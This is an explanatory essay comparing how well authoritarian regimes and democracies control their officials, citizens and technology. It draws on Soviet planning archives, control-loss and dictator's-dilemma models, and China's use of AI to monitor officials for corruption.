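# Whether authoritarian regimes control people and technology better than democracies, and what this means for concentrated power through AI

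## What it means for a government to control people or technology

A government is authoritarian if its citizens cannot remove it through free and fair elections. Political scientists also call such governments autocracies or dictatorships. They range from Stalin's Soviet Union to present-day states where the incumbent almost always wins elections, and scholars have argued for most of a century about how much control they really have. They might seem to have more than democracies, since a dictator can jail a critic or ban a machine without winning a vote or a court case. Many economists and political scientists think they have less, because subordinates water down a dictator's orders and hide bad news, so much of what he orders isn't done.

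### Kinds of government

*The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) defines a democracy as a government that people have a regular opportunity to replace by voting, which excludes regimes that only imitate elections. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from V-Dem, a research project that scores countries on hundreds of political attributes, uses a stricter definition. It requires universal suffrage, free and recurring elections, elected officials who actually hold power, and enough freedom of speech and association for parties to compete. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that can check the executive.

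By that measure, the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and 74% of people lived in the autocracies. Twenty-one countries are so close to the dividing line that the true number of autocracies could be as low as 84 or as high as 105. Thirty-five of the 92 are closed autocracies, such as China and North Korea. The others, which in V-Dem's coding include Russia and India, let several parties run but hold unfair elections.

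A totalitarian regime is an authoritarian regime that tries to direct every part of social life, not only politics. The political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski gave the best-known description in 1956. Brooker's *Non-Democratic Regimes* summarises it as six features that support one another: an ideology, a single party usually under one leader, a police force that rules by terror, a monopoly of communications, a monopoly of weapons, and a centrally directed economy. Few governments have qualified as totalitarian. The philosopher Hannah Arendt counted only Hitler's Germany from 1938 and Stalin's Soviet Union from 1929, and treated the Soviet Union's postwar satellites as an extension.

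Most dictators want less than total control. *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (Wintrobe, 1990) models two extremes, a "tin-pot" ruler who spends as little as possible on staying in office so that he can enjoy its luxuries, and a totalitarian who wants as much power over the population as he can get. Many newer autocracies have also dropped grand ideology. According to VoxEU's *The changing dictatorships*, their propaganda aims to raise the ruler's ratings, and their censors bribe and pressure the private press instead of abolishing it.

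Authoritarian regimes also differ in who can restrain the leader. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and sorted them by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces. The ruling party has this control in a dominant-party regime, the officers collectively in a military regime, and the royal family in a monarchy. In a personalist regime, the leader and a narrow circle around him have it. A regime led by a general counts as personalist if his fellow officers no longer control him.

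These types of regime are likely to differ in what they can get done. A ruling party may have members in every factory and village, who can carry instructions down and complaints up, and it can outlive its leader. A junta has discipline and guns but few people who know how to run a school system, and its members command troops who could remove the leader and often do. Geddes and her co-authors found that 16 to 20% of leaders of military regimes lose office each year, compared with about 5% of monarchs. A personalist ruler has no colleagues who can block his decisions, but this also means that none can correct his mistakes. He also has strong reason to put his own survival ahead of his other goals, since 69% of personalist leaders who fell were exiled, imprisoned or killed, compared with 37% in dominant-party regimes.

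*Why Dictatorships Fall* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) reports that concentrating power in one man makes military-led regimes last longer but party-led regimes end sooner. A dictator's death is especially likely to set off a crisis when he has concentrated great power in himself.

### Three senses of control

People can mean three things when they say that a government is in control. The first is holding power, or durability, which means the ruler stays in office. The second is compliance, which means people do what the government orders. The third is steering, which means the results the ruler wanted come about.

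A government can easily have one of these without the others. In Nazi Germany, local party leaders could make townspeople attend meetings and look enthusiastic, which the historian William Sheridan Allen, quoted by Brooker, called largely "a mutually agreed charade". The party had ordered the meetings to win people over but often failed to do so, so it had compliance without steering. The tin-pot ruler in Wintrobe's model has even less control, since he may hold power for decades while hardly anyone outside the capital follows his decrees. The reverse can happen in democracies, where the tax office goes on collecting taxes after the leaders who introduced them lose an election and leave office.

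The same three senses apply to technology. A government may want engineers to build something, to stop building it, or to use it only for approved purposes. The people who design, buy, copy and smuggle a technology have their own interests, so controlling it largely means controlling them. A ministry that gets every laboratory to sign a pledge has a form of compliance, but it has steering only if the laboratories then change their work.

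### Reach and arbitrary power

*The autonomous power of the state*, by the sociologist Michael Mann (1984), explains why a government can look all-powerful and still get little done. It distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, who shouts "off with his head".[^rq] She gets her wish at once if the person is at hand, but has trouble reaching subjects who are out of sight.

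Taxation shows how a democracy can have less freedom than a dictatorship to do as it likes with any one person, yet far more ability to change what millions of people do. In a modern democracy, employers deduct income tax from wages and send it to the state with a record of who earned what. The tax office can check that record against each worker's own return. Nobody has to make a threat, and the system works as well in a remote village as in the capital. Mann points out that no state could assess and tax incomes at source before about 1850. A dictatorship, by contrast, may jail critics whenever it likes but keep no reliable record of what people earn. Its police have to find and arrest each critic. The arrests may frighten other people into silence, but they raise no revenue for the roads or clinics the ruler has promised.

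Because the two kinds of power vary independently, Mann sorted states into four types:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: Rome, ancient Egypt, Persia | Authoritarian: roughly, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union |

Mann uses "authoritarian" more narrowly than most writers, for states that are strong in both ways. He thought even these states probably had somewhat less reach because they held arbitrary power. His evidence is that neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. This is the right sort of comparison, because all three states were attempting the same task at the same time. But Mann makes it in a parenthesis and gives no figures. Germany and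 the Soviet Union were also vast land powers fighting each other on their own soil, so their war was different from Britain's. His suggestion is worth testing, but this comparison gives it little support.

In a democracy, this reach belongs to the state, not to its leader. Mann describes a bureaucracy as having great capacity but being unable to set its own goals, and he thinks democratic states are strong against individuals and weaker groups but feeble against dominant ones. Reach built for one purpose can also serve another. For example, a leader who took over a democracy would inherit its tax records. A later article on Mann's terms, *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, raises the possibility that infrastructural power could be used for despotic ends, especially in wartime, though such power also gives firms and citizens' groups ways to contest what the state does.

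### Getting other people to do what you want

Suppose a homeowner hires a builder to repair a roof. The owner wants it to last thirty years, while the builder wants to get paid and move on to the next job. The owner also cannot see whether the layer under the tiles is sound. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which a principal (the owner) needs an agent (the builder) whose interests differ from his own and whose work he cannot fully observe. The owner can watch the work all day, hold back part of the payment until after the winter, hire a surveyor, or give the job to a cousin he trusts. Each option has drawbacks. For example, the cousin may be a bad builder, and the surveyor is another agent who might do careless work.

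Governments face the principal-agent problem at every level. A president who orders a vaccination campaign relies on a minister, who relies on provincial officials, who rely on clinic staff. Each is the agent of the person above and the principal of the people below. Egorov and Sonin observe that no dictator rules alone. They compare models of a dictator and a subordinate to models of a firm as a principal and an agent, which help economists think about organisations but are too simple to describe a real one accurately.

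Unlike a builder working on a roof, a dictator's agents can seize what they were hired to look after. Egorov and Sonin cite a count by the political scientist Milan Svolik in which coups deposed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. A dictator therefore has to judge both whether the people he appoints will do the job and whether they will turn on him, and the person most likely to do the job well may also be the most likely to turn on him.

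Democracies have this problem too. Civil servants may delay carrying out a minister's orders, and politicians may break their promises to voters. But democracies also have newspapers, courts and opposition parties with their own reasons to expose a failed programme. A dictator who allowed the same scrutiny might get better-run clinics, but he would also give his rivals grounds to criticise him and a way to reach the public. Many dictators choose to censor, and Egorov and Sonin list worse policy decisions and worse implementation among the drawbacks. Dictators do have substitutes for open scrutiny, such as secret opinion surveys, informers and a partly free press, though how well these work is an empirical question.

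### Two views of concentrated authority

One tradition holds that totalitarian leaders really do concentrate power in their own hands. Friedrich and Brzezinski (1969), in *The General Characteristics of Totalitarian Dictatorship*, described totalitarian rule as autocracy adapted to twentieth-century industrial society, with a leadership accountable only to itself. As Brooker notes, they thought that four of their six features of totalitarian rule involved technology, and that the modern totalitarian leader, who had tools such as radio and tanks that earlier tyrants lacked, held more nearly absolute power than any political leader before him. They expected terror to decline with time, because a generation raised under the system would conform out of habit and need much less policing.

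Arendt went further. In her account, the leader's subordinates are trained solely to pass on and carry out his commands, and he can count on their loyalty to the death. If that were true, the totalitarian state would have solved its principal–agent problem. Friedrich and Brzezinski were more careful, and allowed for "islands of separateness", such as churches and universities, where a person could stay aloof. Walicki, in *From Stalinism to Post-Communist Pluralism*, recalls that the classical theories portrayed these regimes as controlling minds and virtually immune to change from within. The dismantling of Stalinism from 1956 seriously undermined that view.

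Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, studied six AI systems in use in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including licence-plate readers, facial-recognition vans and a policing platform. They argue that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of watching a population. In both the democracies and the autocracies, they found features that enable authoritarian practices, such as police access to administrative data and safeguards that exist mainly on paper. Because the study maps how the systems were built and run, its evidence is more about capacity than about whether anyone's behaviour changed. The EA Forum entry *Totalitarianism* lists lie detection, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous surveillance as ways AI could entrench a totalitarian regime, perhaps permanently ("stable totalitarianism"), but grants that AI could also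 destabilise one.

Scepticism about government control starts with the limits of what a ruler can know. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is never all in one place. A shipper knows which boat is leaving half empty this week, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. To send such facts to a capital as statistics, officials have to lump unlike things together, which loses the details that matter for the decision. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to make many of the decisions, using prices to learn what he needs to know about the rest of the economy. He was arguing against central planning, which elected governments also do and a dictator can avoid by leaving markets alone. His argument applies most strongly to rulers who try to direct everything.

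Two other economists extended the argument from knowledge to obedience and fear. Gordon Tullock argued that an order loses some of its intent at each level of a hierarchy, so a large organisation does much that its head never asked for. Wintrobe added the "dictator's dilemma". *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) restates it as the claim that repression leaves a ruler less secure by reducing what he knows about discontent. As the title suggests, the claim has critics.

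The two camps partly mean different things by control. Those impressed by concentrated authority point mostly to compliance and to rulers who hold power for decades, while the sceptics point mostly to failures of steering, and a single regime can provide examples of both. But they also disagree about whether fear, organisation and good files can replace honest reports and willing cooperation. If these substitutes work, a sufficiently well-equipped dictatorship should be able to steer as well as a democracy or better. Otherwise, more equipment may bring a ruler more obedience and a longer tenure without giving him the society he wants.

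AI revives this dispute because most of the weaknesses the sceptics describe come from a ruler's dependence on other people, such as officials who slant their reports and soldiers who may refuse to fire. If machines can do enough of the officials' and soldiers' work, evidence from past dictatorships may be a poor guide to future ones.

### How to judge a claim of control

To judge whether a regime controls something well, we need to know what the government ordered, what happened, what was spent or lost in the process, and how a democracy did at a similar task.

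To judge a government's control, we need to know what it wanted and whether its actions caused the result, because rulers take credit for changes that would have happened anyway and a published aim may not be the real one. A rigged election, for example, fails to measure opinion but may succeed as a show of strength. Evidence of the result needs to come from someone other than the officials responsible for it. The costs of control include police wages, the arrest of harmless people, and the work left undone while everybody attended meetings. The comparison with a democracy matters most, because no government gets perfect obedience, so falling short of it is not enough to show that a dictatorship is weak.

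That comparison is usually difficult because countries also differ in wealth, size, the enemies they face and how soon their failures become public. A democracy's failures tend to reach the newspapers within months, while a dictatorship's may stay in a closed archive until the regime falls. Counting known failures will therefore usually make the dictatorship look better than it was.

[^rq]: In Lewis Carroll's book the character who shouts this is the Queen of Hearts; the Red Queen belongs to the sequel.

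## How orders weaken on the way down a hierarchy

Gordon Tullock argued in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) that an order loses some of its intent at each level of a hierarchy. Each official has to interpret the order and fit it to local conditions before passing it on, and control loss is the share of the intent lost along the way. In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), Anthony Downs stated the idea as a law: the larger an organisation becomes, the weaker the control people at the top have over what it does. He added that subordinates respond to tighter control by trying harder to evade it, and that an attempt to control one large organisation tends to create another.

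### The arithmetic of control loss

Suppose a health minister orders clinics to vaccinate children in the most remote villages first. The provincial office tells its districts to start with remote villages that have a road. The district office is short of fuel and picks the ones near its depot. The clinic has to report how many injections it gives, so it gives most of them in town, where that is easiest. Nobody has refused the order, but few children in the most remote villages have been vaccinated.

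If officials at each level of a hierarchy preserve a fraction *a* of the intent behind an order, then *aⁿ* of it remains after *n* levels. When *a* = 0.9, less than half of the original intent remains after seven levels (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

| Share surviving each level | After 3 levels | After 7 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97% | 93% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 48% |
| 0.8 | 51% | 21% |

A ruler can therefore gain a lot from slightly more faithful officials, or from fewer levels. But with fewer levels, each boss supervises more people and has less time to watch each one.

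Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, built this loss into a model of a firm. If every manager supervises *s* people, and each level preserves a fraction *a* of the useful work per worker, an extra level multiplies the workforce by *s* but the useful work by only *a* × *s*. With five subordinates per manager and *a* = 0.9, an order that passes down seven levels reaches 78,125 workers, who do as much useful work as about 37,000 perfectly directed ones. Each new level still adds useful work, but at a higher cost per unit, until another level is no longer worth its wages. A dictator who does not mind the expense can keep adding levels, so the model allows for a dictatorship that wastes half its effort and still builds a great deal.

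The number 0.9 is an illustration, since intent has no natural unit. The formula also assumes that every level loses the same share, that all the losses compound, and that the person at the top cannot see past his immediate subordinates. It fails when subordinates want what the ruler wants, as soldiers defending their home town may. It also fails when the ruler can easily see the result himself, though he may see only part of it. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005), a review of research in the Soviet archives, reports that Stalin's prisoners finished the White Sea–Baltic Canal on time and on budget, which raised hopes for more forced labour, but the canal was too shallow for effective use.

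Subordinates can also take orders further than their leaders want. Gregory's *The Dictator's Orders* describes a campaign that Stalin started in 1929 against factory managers and engineers suspected of sabotage. Local party officials and police jailed so many specialists that production suffered, and in January 1931 the Politburo, the party's top committee, told them to stop removing the directors of major factories without permission. Local officials had carried out the campaign enthusiastically because it let them take over factories, and they largely ignored the new order. The party leadership was still rebuking them in April 1933.

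### Obeying, shirking and stealing

Harrison (2005), in *The Fundamental Problem of Command*, explains control loss through the choice each official faces. A superior gives him an order, the resources to carry it out, and a wage. The official can obey, shirk (keep the wage without doing the work), or steal the resources and trade them privately. If the two deal with each other only once, the official always does better by shirking than by obeying.

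Repeated dealings give the superior a threat, since he can dismiss anyone who disobeys. Let *w* be the wage, *e* the value of the effort saved by shirking, and *δ* the value today of one unit of pay next month. The official prefers to obey if the wages he would lose are worth more than the effort he would save:

δw / (1 − δ) > e

Most of a ruler's difficulty in getting orders obeyed is in detecting disobedience. With a wage of 100 and a discount factor of *δ* = 0.9, a subordinate's future wages are worth 900. If he is certain to be caught and lose them, he won't shirk to save effort worth 30. But if the chance of detection is only one in fifty, his expected loss falls to 18, and shirking leaves him better off.

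An official can profit from stealing only if he can trust the people he trades with. The Soviet state made private deals a crime, so nobody could go to court when a partner cheated. Harrison argues that the resulting mistrust protected the state's property by making large or complicated thefts hard to organise.

### Targets, ratchets and rescues

In the Soviet planned economy, the state planning commission, Gosplan, negotiated targets with industrial ministries, which passed them through their branch administrations to factories. Three features of this system gave even diligent, honest managers good reasons not to do what the leadership wanted.

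One reason orders weakened was that superiors rewarded what they could measure. A factory made too many different things for planners to list, so they set its target in roubles. Suppose the plan called for 100 engines at 1,000 roubles each. A manager who persuaded the buyer to accept 80 engines at 1,250 roubles also met the plan, with less work. Gregory and Harrison report that in 1934 the managers of an aircraft factory received a reprimand for poor-quality work and, days later, a reward for fulfilling the plan in roubles. The leadership sometimes demanded attention to quality or costs as well. But Markevich and Gregory (2003) found in *Soviet Planning Archives* that many factories worked out their targets for such things only afterwards, to complete their reports, so those targets could not guide production.

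Another was the ratchet effect, in which this year's success raises next year's target. Planners lacked the information to work out what a factory could produce, so they set each target by adding to the last result. A factory with a target of 100 lorries might be able to make 120. If it did, its next target might be 125, which it would miss. If it made 102, the next target might be 105, which it could easily beat. Managers therefore had reason to hold back. They also asked for more supplies than they needed. When the minister of heavy industry asked how his factories could meet their production plans with half the supplies they had requested, an official replied that they had fulfilled 102% of the plan with 40% of the requested supplies, and 103% with 40% the year before.

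The economist János Kornai identified the remaining one, the soft budget constraint. A firm has a soft budget constraint if it can expect the state to rescue it when it overspends. A government may intend to let wasteful firms fail, but once a half-built steelworks runs out of money, finishing it looks better than abandoning it. Managers foresee this, so they have little reason to economise, though they still have to spend time lobbying for rescues. Gregory and Harrison found that Soviet trusts were already moving money from profitable to loss-making enterprises in the mid-1920s, and that the state quickly abandoned attempts to impose discipline.

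These problems also made reform hard. At the end of 1932 Sergo Ordzhonikidze, then minister of heavy industry, cancelled the central plans for supplying equipment to the iron, steel, coal and oil industries and told producers and buyers to make their own arrangements. Buyers with no firm limit on their spending placed vastly inflated orders. Suppliers had no instructions on whom to serve first, and the law made it a crime to refuse an order. The following spring the Politburo pushed out the most radical reformers.

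### How far factories carried out Stalin's plans

The published targets of the early 1930s suggest that factories fell far short. Trotsky (1932), Stalin's exiled rival, gave these figures for 1931:

| Millions of tons | Plan | Output | Share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast iron | 7.9 | 4.9 | 62% |
| Steel | 8.8 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Rolled steel | 6.7 | 4.0 | 60% |

Trotsky was not a neutral source, but the iron figure fits an internal one. Ordzhonikidze told his colleagues that his plants had made about 5 million tons in 1930. Time magazine later reported that steel output in 1934 was 9.6 million tons, about half of the revised first five-year plan's target of 19.5 million for 1932–33.

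Control loss explains only part of these gaps, because the targets were often impossible. In November 1931 the Politburo itself cut the 1932 iron target from 17 million tons to 9 or 10 million. The encyclopedia article *Five-Year Plan* argues that Stalin used the first plan largely to expose and punish moderates, and cared about missed targets mainly because he could use them against those moderates. If so, he did not expect to reach the published targets.

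The archives opened after the Soviet collapse hold better evidence of how planning worked day to day. Historians searching the ministries' files found just one finalised annual plan, for light industry in 1939. All the others were drafts that almost any superior could change. By 15 September 1938, heavy industry's branch administrations had approved only 71.5% of their factories' plans for that year, and some large textile firms near Moscow had not seen an annual plan for years. Markevich and Gregory caution that a late plan does not prove there was no planning, since public universities also often start the year without an approved budget. Soviet factories likewise relied on provisional agreements, but these gave them no protection when someone higher up wanted something else. In 1946 the aviation minister complained that it would be better to have one plan than to change it twenty times.

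Some of the changes came from the very top. *The Wheels of A Command Economy* (Lazarev and Gregory, 2001) studied motor vehicles because the state controlled and monitored them so closely that they should show central allocation at its best. After a Politburo commission approved a plan for the first quarter of 1933, the Politburo changed it, tripling the Kazakh party committee's share and giving 90% of cars to the bodies overseeing farms. When an order changes this often, subordinates who fail to carry out the original version are not disobeying.

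In 1930 Stalin warned his colleague Molotov that without a body to check that the leadership's directives were carried out, they would "remain completely on paper". But he had few people to do the checking. The party's Central Committee had a staff of 375 that January, and in the government's inner planning office one person and a secretary dealt with all automobile and aviation business. The ministries each had thousands of specialists and drafted many of the decrees they were supposed to obey. Subordinates also avoided blame by sending decisions back up to their superiors. In the 1930s the Politburo made between 2,300 and 3,500 recorded decisions a year, some about vegetable prices in Moscow.

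Threats did not solve the problem either. After 1940 it was a crime for workers to leave their jobs without permission, and for managers not to report those who did. Yet in eight branches of industry in 1947, almost a third of a million desertions led to fewer than 55,000 convictions, or about 16%. Managers needed their workers' goodwill, so they covered up many lesser offences, and police and courts in the countryside sheltered young people who had run away from factories.

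Subordinates sometimes made the plan work by breaking the rules. Factories that lacked supplies traded with one another illegally, in one case for a suitcase full of cigarettes. Superiors tended to tolerate such deals if the proceeds went into production and to punish managers who enriched themselves. By the letter of the orders, these deals counted as control loss, but output would probably have been lower without them.

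Stalin got much of what he wanted on the largest questions. Gregory and Harrison cite estimates that real national output doubled between 1928 and 1937 and that real investment quadrupled, because the regime held down consumption. The Soviet economy also survived the German invasion and later produced nuclear weapons. Stalin could steer the balance between factories and consumer goods, but he had much less control over what each factory made, at what cost and how well. From Williamson's model, we would expect a similar pattern of large results at great expense.

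### Democracies and large firms have hierarchies too

Harrison acknowledges that the problem of command exists in every complex hierarchy, including efficient companies. Democracies have their own versions of the Soviet distortions. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) described English hospitals that had to treat emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and that kept some waiting in ambulances outside until staff could meet the target. Government departments rush to spend their budgets before the year ends, for fear of getting less next time. In 2008 and 2009 the United States rescued banks and carmakers.

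Democracies and market economies add checks from outside the chain of command. A newspaper report about an empty clinic reaches the minister without passing through the district and provincial offices. An independent auditor can check the clinic's accounts against the building itself. A supplier can sue a customer who breaks a contract, while a Soviet factory usually had to appeal to a superior or to a state arbitrator. Competition works even if the head of a firm never learns what went wrong, because customers leave and the firm shrinks or closes.

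Stalin tried to create substitutes. He made Gosplan responsible for honest reports rather than production, so that it would have less reason to deceive him, and he set up inspectorates and used the secret police. But all of them depended on his favour and got their information mostly from the producers. Markevich finds in *How Much Control is Enough?* that Stalin behaved as if he wanted the most efficient inspection he could get, as long as his inspectors stayed loyal and rival centres of power did not produce a "chaos of orders". A newspaper does not cause this confusion, because it can expose a factory manager but cannot give him orders.

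The same independence makes it harder for democracies to act in the first place. *Implementation* (1973), by Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, follows a federal programme to create jobs in Oakland, California. The programme had money and broad support, but years later officials had spent only a small part of the money. Pressman and Wildavsky counted about 70 separate agreements that the programme needed. Even if each had a 99% chance of success, the chance of getting all 70 would be slightly under half, by the same arithmetic as control loss. A dictator can overrule many of those who would block such a programme.

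Good comparisons are rare, so it is unclear which of the two effects is larger. In the worst years of the 1930s, more than 15% of Soviet investment went into adding to the stock of unfinished construction, but Gregory and Harrison point out that nobody had compared unfinished construction under planning and markets. The argument that democracies carry out orders better therefore rests more on reasoning about outside checks than on measured differences, and it is weaker for tasks that need many agencies to agree.

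### Using AI to watch officials

AI could reduce control loss by making disobedience easier to detect. In the example above, raising the chance of detection from one in fifty to one in ten raises the official's expected loss from 18 to 90, so the official now does better by obeying. In Calvo and Wellisz's (1978) model, control loss can limit a firm's size if employees know when someone is checking on them, but if they cannot tell, the number of levels does not limit it. Software that might be checking any transaction at any time comes close to the second case.

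China has tried using AI to monitor its own officials. Chen (2019) described one such system, Zero Trust, in the *South China Morning Post* article *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies built the system, which could draw on more than 150 government databases. It mapped officials' families and friends and looked for signs of corruption, such as a sudden rise in savings or a relative's bid for a public contract. It then estimated the chance that an official was corrupt and alerted the authorities if the estimate passed a threshold. It could also check satellite images to see whether a village had built the road it had received money for.

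According to Chen, the system had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. It ran in only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative areas. A researcher said the rollout was limited to avoid large-scale resistance from bureaucrats, but the system met resistance anyway. By the time the article appeared in February 2019, Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county had switched it off, and an official in one of the places still using it spoke of "enormous pressure".

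Gunitsky (2026) concludes in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that Zero Trust probably worked too well for local governments to tolerate. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin, and much of it comes from unnamed people who worked on the project. Officials also had more respectable objections, since no law gave the system access to sensitive databases and it could not explain its conclusions well. The number of officials caught also doesn't show that the system beat ordinary methods. China disciplined more than 1.4 million people over the same period, and 1% of that would be 14,000.

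The effort continued after the rollback. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes national guidelines that followed a call by Xi Jinping in January 2025 for better anti-corruption tools. That month, investigators in Zhejiang province detained Feng Jiang, an administrator of state assets, after AI flagged suspicious bidding for several public projects. They found that he had taken bribes to pay off members of the committees that reviewed tenders. A local official said there were too many tenders for people to examine them all. One case publicised by state television is weak evidence of how much corruption the software prevents, but it does show that local resistance in 2019 did not permanently stop officials from using AI to find corruption.

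Even very good monitoring would address only some causes of control loss. It should work best against theft and shirking. It does not help if the ruler measures the wrong thing, because officials will then pursue the wrong target more faithfully. It might weaken the ratchet effect by revealing how much a factory can produce, but a manager who expects this has a reason not to build the extra capacity. A government that rescues failing firms usually knows they are failing, so more information would not stop the rescues. Harrison also notes a pattern that could recur. The cost of information fell throughout the twentieth century, but central monitoring became less effective after about 1970, as services and more varied products made output harder to measure.

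Some control loss protects people from their government. An official who can quietly delay a vaccination campaign can also delay an order to arrest journalists. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. AI can merge and analyse records once kept in separate systems, which lets a leader identify and punish disloyal officials in large numbers. Nagawa wants democracies to update the laws that protect civil servants before this happens.

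The Zero Trust case suggests that the danger depends partly on who runs the system. Local governments could switch it off because they ran it, and it monitored their own staff. A national leader who controlled the databases directly would not need local governments' consent.

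## Why accurate information fails to reach the ruler

A ruler whose officials obey every order still needs to know what to order and whether the orders worked. Suppose the transport minister of a dictatorship opens a new bus route in a provincial town. The driver knows the bus runs empty all morning, but he tells the inspector it is popular because the minister chose the route. He also knows that a stop two streets away gets overcrowded whenever the factory changes shifts early. He has no reason to hide this, but it has never occurred to him that anyone in the capital would want to know.

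Hayek's knowledge problem concerns facts scattered among millions of people, like the crowded stop. Elected governments have this problem, and so would a ruler whom everybody loved. In Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma, people hide facts such as the empty bus because they are afraid. Even a chief with only fifty subjects would have this problem if he punished people for bringing him bad news.

### Knowledge that no one can collect

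When Hayek wrote in 1945, many economists treated planning as a mathematical problem. The planner had to find the best use of every resource, given everyone's preferences and every known way of making things. Hayek accepted that this problem could be solved in theory. He objected that nobody could ever gather the data in one place, and that many of the facts would have changed by the time a ministry had tabulated them. He thought the economic problem was mainly one of adapting quickly to such changes.

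Some of this knowledge is hard to put into words. A baker can feel when dough is ready, but an apprentice who has only read the baker's instructions will probably ruin the first few loaves.

Prices let people use one another's knowledge without anyone collecting it. In Hayek's example, a source of tin is lost. The price of tin rises, and manufacturers who can use less of it do so, without knowing why the price rose. To get the same result, a planner would have to learn of the shortage, find every user of tin, and work out which ones could most easily do without it.

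### Why people cheer a ruler they dislike

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating views one does not hold, out of fear or social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) he applied the idea to democracies as well as communist states, since people everywhere hide opinions when they might lose friends or a job for voicing them. But citizens of a democracy can vote in secret, and they don't risk prison by telling a pollster the truth.

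Kuran also argued that people decide whether to speak out partly by watching others. Suppose ten people in a square all dislike the ruler. One will jeer whatever happens, another will jeer if one person already has, another if two have, and so on up to nine. Once the boldest person starts, all ten end up jeering. But if the second-boldest person is slightly more timid and waits for two others, the boldest jeers alone and the police take him away. The second crowd dislikes the ruler as much as the first but looks loyal. A ruler might not be able to tell which kind of crowd he has, even from an honest secret poll.

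The standard example is Nicolae Ceauşescu, the communist ruler of Romania. In August 1968, tens of thousands of people in a square in central Bucharest cheered him as he denounced the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia. In December 1989 he spoke in the same square to condemn unrest in the city of Timişoara. Party officials had assembled the crowd, but it jeered him, and film of the speech shows his shock. He was executed four days later. He knew there was some discontent, since his forces had already fired on protesters in Timişoara, but he misjudged both the mood in Bucharest and the loyalty of the army, which changed sides the day after the speech.

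Ceauşescu's fall fits Wintrobe's claim that the more people fear a ruler, the less he knows about what they think and the less secure he is.

### Does repression make a ruler less secure?

Gehlbach and colleagues tested this reasoning with a mathematical model in the *American Journal of Political Science*. In the model, a ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both put the probability that he is popular at *p*. Crowds always cheer a popular ruler. They cheer an unpopular one with probability *q*, which rises with repression, and otherwise they jeer.

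After hearing the crowd, the ruler decides whether to mobilise his security forces. Mobilising costs him less in a more repressive state, where the forces are already on the payroll. The opposition then decides whether to rebel, at a cost *k*, measured as a share of what power is worth. A rebellion succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and has not mobilised.

If the crowd jeers, the ruler knows he is unpopular, so he mobilises and survives. If it cheers, the probability that he really is popular is

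p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The opposition stays quiet if the probability that the ruler is unpopular is no more than *k*. If *p* and *k* are both 0.4, the opposition rebels against a ruler who has not mobilised if it is less than 60% sure that he is popular.

| Chance that crowds cheer an unpopular ruler (*q*) | Belief that a cheered ruler is popular | Opposition's response if he does not mobilise |
|---|---|---|
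| 0.2 | 77% | Stays quiet |
| 0.44 | 60% | Stays quiet |
| 0.7 | 49% | Rebels |
| 0.95 | 41% | Rebels |

When *q* is 0.7, a ruler who hears cheers can either pay to mobilise, perhaps against a threat that does not exist, or save the money and accept a 49% chance of survival. He will save the money if mobilising would cost more than about half of what his office is worth to him.

Wintrobe's conclusion therefore holds only at some levels of repression. With little repression, the ruler is safe, because he learns of danger from jeers and his opponents stay at home when they hear cheers. With moderate repression, he may gamble and lose. When *q* is 0.7, his overall chance of survival is 58%, including the times when he hears jeers. With very heavy repression, mobilising is so easy that he does it routinely and survives despite having almost no idea what people think.

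The dilemma also depends on what the opposition believes. A ruler's ignorance would do him no harm if his opponents believed the cheers, so he can gain by persuading them that he is popular. He can do this by holding an election that he manages but could still lose. Suppose he chooses the candidates and observers so that a popular ruler always wins and an unpopular one wins 63% of the time. When *q* is 0.7, a victory raises the opposition's belief that he is popular to 60%, just enough to keep it quiet. His chance of surviving without mobilising rises from 49% to 81%. He has to accept some risk of losing, because a victory that was certain in advance would convince nobody. Augusto Pinochet of Chile, for example, lost a plebiscite and had to step down.

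Gehlbach and colleagues find that a ruler who can hold managed elections may choose more repression than he otherwise would, because he depends less on believable displays of public support. This result applies when a repressive apparatus is neither very easy nor very hard to build. A ruler who can build one easily may instead choose less repression.

*Calibrating the dictator's dilemma*, a replication that confirmed the mathematics, notes that the model uses a single number for repressiveness to set both how much people hide and how easily the ruler can mobilise. A regime might be able to change one without the other, for example by buying better riot equipment while its people stay just as frightened. Nobody has estimated this number for any real government. The model also assumes that security forces obey, but Ceauşescu's eventually did not.

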